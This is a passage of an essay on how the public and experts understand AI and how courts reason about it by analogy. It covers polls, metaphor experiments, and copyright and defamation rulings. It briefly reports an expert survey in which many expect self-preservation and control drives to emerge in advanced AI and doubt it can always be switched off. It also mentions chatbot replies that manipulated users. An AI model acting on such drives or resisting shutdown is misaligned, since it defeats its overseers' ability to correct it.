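A metaphor such as "search engine" may describe what AI is useful for and not how it works. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked about the mechanism directly in August 2025, in a poll of 2,301 American adults with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They weighted the results to match the national population and published the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports what people thought a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt:

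| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Far more people chose the database than the description closest to autocomplete. The database answer is wrong because a model's weights contain no separate record for each fact. But none of the four options described a chatbot that searches the web and then writes its own reply, as many products do. Some people who have seen a chatbot link to its sources may have picked the database as the nearest match.

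Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this belief. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose word prediction and 44 per cent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. A chatbot that retrieved stored answers could look the same on screen as one that generates them, so experience alone gives users little reason to change their minds.

The poll also asked how AI systems learn to write. In Mishra's analysis, 39 per cent chose the most accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33 per cent, especially older people, thought programmers wrote rules for how to write, as they would for a payroll program. A further 23 per cent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. This describes pretraining poorly but is partly true of post-training, since OpenAI's contractors wrote example replies, though for thousands of prompts rather than millions.

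Fifty-one per cent of respondents knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Another 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Bender objects that the word implies perception, and about a fifth of respondents did misunderstand it that way. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but some people may know this without knowing the technical term.

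Mishra also suspects that people who think chatbots look answers up in a database will trust them too much, because they assume the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues' results give it only mixed support. People who compared AI to a library tended to trust it more, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the warmth and competence scores. Those who compared it to a search engine trusted it slightly less than others with similar scores. People who use search engines know that the top result can be wrong, so they may not assume an answer is correct just because it was looked up.

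### Consciousness and intentions

Someone can believe that a chatbot searches a database and still wonder whether it feels anything. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) studied whether people think AI could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. According to a summary in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, most of their American participants attributed at least some experience to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more.

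The University of Waterloo announced the study under the headline "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes", which is a much stronger claim than "at least some". In a later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had people rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). Someone who answers 10 on such a scale allows for some consciousness but thinks it unlikely.

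In the later study, participants also rated ChatGPT separately on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and remembering, and ten related to experience, such as fear and guilt. A single question about whether AI "has a mind" would combine the two, even though someone could reasonably rate ChatGPT high on planning and as low as possible on guilt.

People are more evenly divided on whether chatbots have intentions. In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reported that 37 per cent of American respondents thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47 per cent thought it did not, and 16 per cent were unsure. The survey had only 353 respondents and a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

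A chatbot's style affects whether it seems conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's reflections on itself and expressions of emotion mattered more than how much it seemed to know. The same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely. The article on non-human animals reports that remarks such as "I might be wrong" increased the impression of experience. This could complicate efforts to get chatbots to admit uncertainty, because doing so may make them seem more conscious.

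### How users explain odd behaviour

Interviews can reveal explanations that a multiple-choice question leaves out, such as some ChatGPT users' idea of it as a "super searcher". Lin cites several later studies with similar results. In one, users confused generating text with searching for it, and in another, they misunderstood what a chatbot's different kinds of memory store. In focus groups, people's folk theories influenced how they dealt with chatbots.

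These theories matter most when a chatbot behaves strangely. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. Both groups could be reacting to the same reply, so the novices' fear came at least partly from how they explained it.

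This seems to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that familiarity goes with more attributions of consciousness. But familiarity can mean technical training, knowledge of AI or daily use of chatbots, which may have different effects. Someone familiar with chatbots could also treat a garbled reply as a fault and still suspect that the system has some kind of experience.

Faced with manipulative replies, participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* variously blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

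People outside the United States also commonly describe chatbots in human terms. Turkish users interviewed for *When AI feels more human* often likened ChatGPT to a psychologist, professor or friend, and several wished it could connect with them as a person would. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one student called generative AI a friend "because it is always there for us", while another compared it to a psychologist because it analyses what people tell it. Similar comparisons can therefore lead to different expectations, such as availability from a friend and understanding from a psychologist.

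### Experts also disagree

AI researchers know how language models produce text, but they disagree about what AI will become. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

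| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

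The clusters are overlapping tendencies. Since 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The groups differed much less on whether self-preservation drives will emerge.

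Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety, so their worry may have come before their knowledge of the research. Field also had each participant read one of four short passages about AI. None of the passages changed opinions much, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

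The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative. About 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, perhaps because they were already interested in the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

Field's results can't be compared directly with those from the public. Members of the public who call AI a tool usually mean that it is useful, like a calculator, whereas Field's tool view is a prediction about the goals of future systems and how well people can control them. An expert could reject that prediction and still choose "guessing which words should come next" in the Searchlight poll, because a system that generates text one token at a time can also pursue a goal.

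## Experiments on whether descriptions change beliefs

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether calling AI a thief makes people trust it less, because researchers randomly choose which description each person sees. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how a city should deal with an actual virus or wild beast. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it.

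The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Students who read about a beast were more likely to suggest jailing criminals and passing harsher laws, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest tackling poverty and improving education.

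In a second experiment, changing a single word from "beast" to "virus" had a similar effect. In a third, participants gave a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report that contained neither. The two groups' suggestions did not differ, so merely thinking of beasts or viruses does not explain the result. The comparison seems to affect people's suggestions only when they apply it to crime.

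When the metaphor came in the first sentence, participants tended to ask for further information that fitted it, but it had no effect on their requests when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If this also holds for AI, an article that opens by describing a chatbot as autocomplete will influence readers more than one that ends with that description.

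Participants rarely noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had affected them most, they pointed to the crime figures. A 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Comparing responses to crime described as a beast and as a virus doesn't show what effect either metaphor has on its own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their policy preferences before they read the report. They suspected that later phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", were reinforcing the metaphor, so they tested versions without them.

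None of the four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 967 participants for a reasonable chance of detecting a small effect, so they included at least that many in the fourth experiment.

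Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, but that the metaphors still influenced people in two new experiments. Such a shift could hide a metaphor's effect, because if most people already prefer the policy it suggests, few people are left for it to persuade.

Research on other subjects also points to small effects. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. On average, metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal wording, but the effect varies widely, and some metaphors backfire. Ahrens and colleagues also ran three experiments in which people read an opinion piece in favour of sending United Nations troops into a fictional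 conflict. Depending on the version, the conflict would leave the region "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war. In the first experiment, average support for sending troops ranged only from 5.27 to 5.65 across versions, on a seven-point scale. Unusual metaphors such as "entangled" worked mainly by improving readers' opinion of the text itself.

### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of language models change people's beliefs about them. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The three videos correspond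 to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. They had the same narrator, similar graphics and mostly the same introduction and conclusion.

The machine video is the closest of the three to the autocomplete comparison. Its narrator explains that language models "simply predict what word comes next", add that word to the input and repeat. Viewers then consider how they would finish the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The narrator points out that words such as "summer" narrow the options, and says a mechanism called attention lets a model use such clues in a similar way. The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the most likely, such as "beach" or "waterpark".

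This script is milder than "just autocomplete". The narrator never says that models can't think, and explains attention by comparing the model with the viewer. The script also leaves out post-training, so it describes a base model better than it describes ChatGPT.

The tool video lists uses for language models and gives advice, such as making requests specific. In the companion video, the narrator says that talking to a model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and calls language models "social and intelligent beings". It is also the only video that mentions learning from human feedback. A script can therefore include a relevant fact about training and still give a misleading picture of the product.

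Afterwards, everyone rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted these into cognitive capacities such as remembering things, emotional ones, and physiological ones such as feeling tired. Separate questions, also on seven-point scales, asked how human-like language models are, how far people trusted their results, how confident people felt about using and programming them, and how people felt about them overall. The main differences were as follows:

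| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | Companion video: 5.00 | All other groups: 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | Companion video: 2.15 | All other groups: 1.62 |
| Human-likeness | Companion video: 2.62 | All other groups: 2.15 |
| Trust in the model's results | Tool video: 4.77 | Companion video: 4.31 |
| Confidence in getting a model to do what one wants | Tool video: 5.39; machine video: 5.15 | No video: 4.70 |
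| Overall feelings about language models | Machine video: 4.98 | No video: 4.48 |

Ratings of physiological capacities were close to 1 in every group. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, but only the companion video changed the ratings.

The companion video's effect persisted when the researchers excluded the five capacities its script mentioned. Viewers had apparently inferred further abilities from the comparison to a friend, as Gentner's account of analogy predicts. But the instructions asked people who had watched a video to answer from both their prior experience and what they had just learned, so some may have reported what the video implied without fully believing it.

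People who watched the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, credited language models with about as many mental capacities as people who had watched nothing, and felt more positive about the models. The result suggests that explaining the mechanism doesn't by itself make people think less of a model. It doesn't show how people respond when the speaker says the model "just" predicts the next word and concludes that it understands nothing.

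Viewers of the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to language models but trusted their results less than viewers of the tool video did. This also goes against the common worry that human-like descriptions lead people to see a mind in a chatbot and trust its answers too much. The question was about results in general, so the answers are little evidence of whether people would confide in a chatbot or depend on it emotionally.

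### Do the videos change what people do?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants. This time people also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each one, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half were inconsistent, such as one that answered yes and then explained that diving was completely banned in the area.

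The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. Across all groups, ratings of cognitive capacities were 5.22, down from 5.58 for the same items in the first study. This drop could be due to growing familiarity with AI or to a change in recruitment, since the second study selected people by how often they used language models rather than by how much they knew about AI.

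Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and this figure hardly differed between the four groups. They were much better at noticing inconsistency than error:

| Theta's response | Agreement, all participants | Agreement, machine video |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 87% |
| Inconsistent | 62% | 57% |

People who watched the machine video reacted more strongly to inconsistency than the other groups did. If the videos had no effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear only about 1 per cent of the time. Explaining next-word prediction may therefore have made people slightly more alert to contradictions.

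It's less clear that the explanation protects people from the errors they are most likely to meet. An invented birthday or package name usually comes in a fluent reply that doesn't contradict itself. Half of Theta's consistent responses were wrong, and viewers of the machine video still accepted 87 per cent of the consistent ones. The researchers did not test whether any video helped people reject wrong answers in general, because they had chosen questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer.

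Using Theta also changed some beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average rating of language models' cognitive capacities was 5.41 for those who gave ratings after using Theta and 5.83 for those who gave them before. Among people who had watched the tool video, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33. The analysis was exploratory, and Theta contradicted itself far more often than current chatbots do. A chatbot that performed well might have had the opposite effect.

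### Changing only the wording

The companion video differs from the others in its claims as well as its vocabulary. To isolate vocabulary, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, took published articles about language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and made a human-like and a mechanical version of each with the same content. For example, one article about language models states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the mechanical version has "the mechanisms behind them".

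Each participant read seven to eight pages and answered questions about AI before and after. A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, so the researchers could check whether one reading session can change opinions at all. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the dangers group.

The questions covered five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Some subjects had several measures, for a total of 13.

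An ordinary significance test can't show that wording has no effect, since a study may fail to find an effect simply because it is too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{p(\text{data} \mid H_0)}$$

Under *H*₀ there is no difference, and under *H*₁ there is a difference of a size that the researchers considered plausible in advance. BF₀₁, the inverse of BF₁₀, measures the evidence for no difference. A BF₀₁ of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely under *H*₀ as under *H*₁. The researchers treated a result as inconclusive if both BF₀₁ and BF₁₀ were below 3.

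| Subject | Human-like against mechanical wording | Before and after reading about dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user, developer and AI system | No difference (BF₀₁ = 6.67, 6.36 and 7.32) | No change for user or developer (4.83 and 3.27); inconclusive for the AI system |
| Loss of human control | No difference (7.14) | Inconclusive |
| Replacement of workers, combined measure | No difference (9.17) | No change (7.01) |
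| Effectiveness of safety testing | No difference (7.96) | Less confidence (BF₁₀ = 36.87) |
| Effect on society | No difference (8.21) | More negative (BF₁₀ = 147,324) |

When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and mechanical wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the remaining measure, about whether AI will equal human teachers. For the texts about language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on six.

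These figures depend on the size of effect the researchers considered plausible, which was about an eighth of each scale. When they halved that size, only two of the 13 measures for language models still gave clear evidence of no difference. The study is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect of wording after one reading, but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

The dangers articles lowered people's view of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points. The articles may also have kept fears about losing control higher than they would otherwise have been, which the table's before-and-after comparison of the same group can't show. People answered different, more extreme questions on this subject after the reading, such as whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.29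 to 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral articles, but by only 0.14 points in the dangers group.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, before and after reading. Bender and other critics worry that human-like language spreads, which could happen if readers adopt the wording of what they read. People who had read human-like texts about language models did not pick up more human-like wording than those who had read mechanical ones (BF₀₁ = 17.96). The articles about dangers seemed to increase such wording. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 is below their own threshold of 3.

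### Would you trust this product?

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, pairs of short descriptions of fictional products. The researchers randomly chose which product in each pair to describe with human-like wording and described the other without it. Participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give users better output, or both.

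When choosing for themselves, people picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other one 2,441 times. This split of 51 to 49 per cent could easily be due to chance. Bender was one of the researchers, so the team may have hoped for a different result.

Preferences differed somewhat between products. Participants preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds, even though the researchers changed the type of human-like wording between them. For drones, they preferred mechanical descriptions in the first round but not in the second. With so many products and comparisons, a few such differences would probably arise by chance. Participants' comments suggest that they thought more about what could go wrong. One said they would trust AI more readily to transport goods than to transport people.

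The comments also showed that mechanical wording, which avoids suggesting a mind, can still mislead people about what they are buying. One description said that an email assistant called Cameron was "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence. A participant wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data more than any AI, evidently without realising that Cameron was one. Another preferred a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when its description just didn't mention them. Inie and colleagues consider this a significant risk.

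### Progress or Pandora's box

Few of these experiments measure opinions on what governments should do about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes one that does, as part of a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but they influenced opinion when combined with the texts.

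Comparing the two texts doesn't show whether the progress text raised support or the Pandora's box text lowered it. Neither text explains how AI works. Opening Pandora's box releases evils that nobody can put back, so anyone who accepts that analogy has already accepted a reason to restrict AI. People who accept that a chatbot is like autocomplete still have to decide whether autocomplete needs regulating.

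### Why the results differ

The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues measured different beliefs, so their results need not conflict. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether language models can remember, reason or have intentions. Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, jobs, safety and AI's effect on society, but not about whether AI has a mind. Someone could watch the companion video, come to think that a chatbot has intentions, and still hold its developer responsible for a harmful answer.

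The studies also differed in how much of the message they changed. Only the companion viewers heard that a language model truly cares about them. In Hou and colleagues' study, both versions contained the same facts. For example, both versions of one article about language models compared the performance of OpenAI's o1 on difficult tests with that of PhD students. After reading that comparison, people may not care much whether the next sentence says that the model "thinks about" a problem or "processes" it.

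The crime experiments changed as little as one word, but "beast" and "virus" each suggest a familiar remedy. Verbs such as "understands" don't suggest any particular policy. "Autocomplete" and "spreadsheet" probably fall between these, because they suggest that a system is limited and under the user's control but don't suggest a specific rule. If so, these analogies should affect what people expect a chatbot to do more than which laws people support, although none of these experiments tested that.

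Nearly all of the effects were also measured immediately after a single exposure. Outside the laboratory, people may read that AI "thinks" or "just predicts words" hundreds of times. Small effects could add up, especially if an early metaphor leads people to look for information that fits it, as in the crime experiments. But repeated exposure could also explain why one more text makes so little difference. About 89 per cent of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used a chatbot, and most had probably seen AI described in human terms long before the study. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow people for months while some regularly read one kind of description and others read another.

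None of these studies tests whether describing AI as autocomplete or a spreadsheet, rather than as something else, changes support for regulation. Such an experiment could describe the same chatbot as autocomplete, a spreadsheet, an assistant or a computer program, while keeping the facts about what it can do the same. It would need many participants, since even the crime experiments needed nearly a thousand to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. Researchers could ask about specific rules, such as compulsory safety tests or a company's liability for its chatbot's advice, because people can interpret "more regulation" differently.

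The experiment should also include questions with known answers, such as whether the chatbot can search the web or run a command on someone's computer. Most existing studies measure whether a description changes people's opinions, but not whether it makes them more accurate. If the autocomplete description lowered support for safety tests, these questions would help show whether people had wrongly concluded that the chatbot could not run commands, or had changed their opinion while knowing what it could do.

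## Analogies in court decisions

In experiments, a single comparison has rarely changed opinions much, but it can matter far more in court, because judges are supposed to decide similar cases the same way. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, they look for earlier decisions with similar facts and apply the same rule. When no earlier case involves the new technology, lawyers argue about which older thing it resembles, and the answer can determine who wins. According to *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023), courts use analogies partly because extending an old rule is easier than writing a new one, and because judges who disagree about a law's purpose can still agree that one case resembles another.

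Unlike someone who says "it's just autocomplete", a judge has to explain which similarity matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the federal court for Northern California had to decide whether Anthropic could buy paper books, scan them and throw the originals away. American courts had allowed people to record television programmes to watch later, but not to share copied songs with strangers through Napster. Alsup thought scanning was more like recording, because each scan replaced a paper copy and nothing suggested that Anthropic had shared the scans outside the company.

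### A collage or a reader

Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools" and said the models themselves contain compressed copies of the training images. Maas cites a reply that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The Authors Guild says AI companies often compare training to teaching people, who can then use what they learned to create their own works.

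In the United States, the dispute is mostly about fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which counts in the copier's favour.

The three authors who sued Anthropic argued that its models had memorised their books almost word for word and held compressed copies of them. Alsup assumed that this was true but still ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude ever gave users infringing text, and Anthropic had put filters around the model to prevent this. Alsup likened the filters to Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool shows.

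The reader comparison, which in this case the authors had raised themselves, had more influence on the ruling. They argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to exclude Anthropic from doing so. Alsup replied that nobody can charge people each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also warned of an explosion of competing works. Alsup said they could have made the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

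The comparison did not help Anthropic with the more than seven million pirated books it had downloaded, because that issue depended on how it got the books. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, including books it decided not to use for training. Alsup ruled that building this library was not fair use and ordered a trial. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

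Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called the schoolchildren comparison an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). One person using a language model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time, which no child taught to write can do. Chhabria expected this "market dilution" to decide many future cases against AI companies. He doubted that it would hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books, but thought it could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

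Chhabria also rejected the reader comparison when it would have helped the authors. Law professors supporting them had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and its use was not transformative. Chhabria answered that training a model to predict missing words is "not how a human reads a book". Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, reasoning that learning from a book needs no permission.

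Meta preferred a comparison with game companies that had copied a console's software to learn how to make compatible games. Courts had allowed that copying because the companies needed only the functional parts of the code. Chhabria disagreed with the comparison because a language model learns from word choice and word order, which are how authors express themselves. He also distinguished Meta's models from Google's book search, which would work just as well on books full of gibberish.

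Meta still won, because the 13 authors had barely mentioned market dilution and offered no evidence that Meta's models would dilute the market for their own books. Experts for both sides had also failed to get more than 50 tokens of any of those books out of Meta's Llama models. One version of Llama has, however, memorised nearly all of a few famous novels. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that Chhabria did not analyse whether the weights themselves were copies. His ruling also left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

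The two judges therefore agreed that the training before them was fair use but disagreed about how future cases should be decided. The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's rejection of the teaching comparison. In *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), the Authors Alliance, another writers' organisation, criticised his reasoning, arguing that AI has so far tended to enhance human creativity rather than replace it. Chhabria's objection is persuasive if the legal question is market harm, because the number of competing works affects that harm. But measuring the harm requires evidence such as book sales, which neither comparison provides.

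### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In Germany, OpenAI also relied on the idea of learning when GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, sued it over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store texts but reflect patterns learned from all the training data. LG München I (2025), a regional court in Munich, ruled that the lyrics were in the model in a form that people could reproduce, and that it made no difference whether one called this storing or learning.

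The court based this finding on tests. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a song title, without letting it search the web. The lyrics in the replies contained changes but were clearly recognisable. OpenAI accused GEMA of provoking the replies and submitted a riddle to show how a user could do this. Its 13 questions asked for things such as six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's questions had been much simpler.

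OpenAI also objected that nobody could identify a separate piece of the model that held a particular song. The Munich judges used MP3 and JPEG files to explain how a model could still contain a copy. An MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear but is still legally a copy of the music, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. Chiang had used a JPEG for a different purpose, to explain why chatbots get details wrong.

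These comparisons helped the judges apply European Union legislation, which covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". That wording makes it hard to argue that storage in a model's weights does not count. OpenAI also invoked an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns. The judges accepted that this exception covers copies made to prepare training data, but ruled that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model.

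The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. That would have required an unintended gap in the law and comparable interests at stake. The exception permits copying that hardly affects what authors can earn from their work, while memorised lyrics do affect it. Extending it would also have made authors bear, without payment, a risk that only the model's operator creates.

*Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the blog TechnoLlama, disagrees with some of the court's language but accepts that a reproduction took place. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, criticises the court for relying on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. Researchers usually test for longer matches. Still, a chatbot given only a song's title is unlikely to produce a 25-word chorus by chance, so a match is good evidence that the model has memorised the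 chorus, but weaker evidence that it has memorised the rest. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images had accused Stability AI, the model's developer, of scraping 12 million images to train it. Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works", Castanet reported in *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

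By then Getty had dropped its broadest claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty gave up the claim about training after Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty also dropped the claim about outputs, saying this was because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. Smith therefore had to decide only whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy but did not accept that this model was one.

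The two decisions need not contradict each other on the technology. The Munich court examined recognisable lyrics from a language model, while the London case concerned a different kind of model.

Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if no actual copy was made. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications", as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. If the appeal judges agree with Getty, whether a model resembles a compressed file may no longer matter in such cases. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the appeal.

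On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) also ruled against the music generator Suno. Among other things, it prohibited Suno from copying certain songs to train a model in the United States. Training abroad had been an obstacle for Getty in London, but it did not prevent the Munich order.

### Autocomplete and Section 230

When a chatbot's answer harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the answer is more like a search engine's suggestion, a publisher's speech, a faulty product or an employee's statement. Copyright courts have tended to hold the company responsible. The Munich judges held OpenAI liable for the lyrics because GEMA had not provoked them with its simple questions. In the Getty case, the court found some trade mark infringement because Getty's watermark appeared in generated images. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* notes that the Getty court held the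 provider responsible rather than users. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing replies from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Courts had already ruled on actual autocomplete. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a businessman whose name, when typed into Google, brought up the suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud". Although Google's software based these suggestions on other people's searches, the court treated them as Google's own content and ruled that they could imply a real connection between him and those terms. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it could be liable if it learned of a violation and failed to act.

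In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. This usually protects a search engine that displays a defamatory sentence from another website. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop.

A company could argue that a chatbot only rearranges other people's words in response to a user's request. The collage comparison describes chatbots the same way, but here that description helps the company. The argument is most plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page it has just found. It is much weaker when the chatbot invents an accusation, because no other person or website provided that information.

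During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content and would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling. A single chatbot answer may also mix quoted and invented text, so the comparison with a search engine could fit only some of its sentences.

### Speech, products and employees

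Even without Section 230, someone suing over a false statement must meet the ordinary requirements of defamation law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the answer. The public's expectation that chatbots make mistakes can therefore help AI companies in court. The ruling gives them less protection when a reader believed the answer and acted on it.

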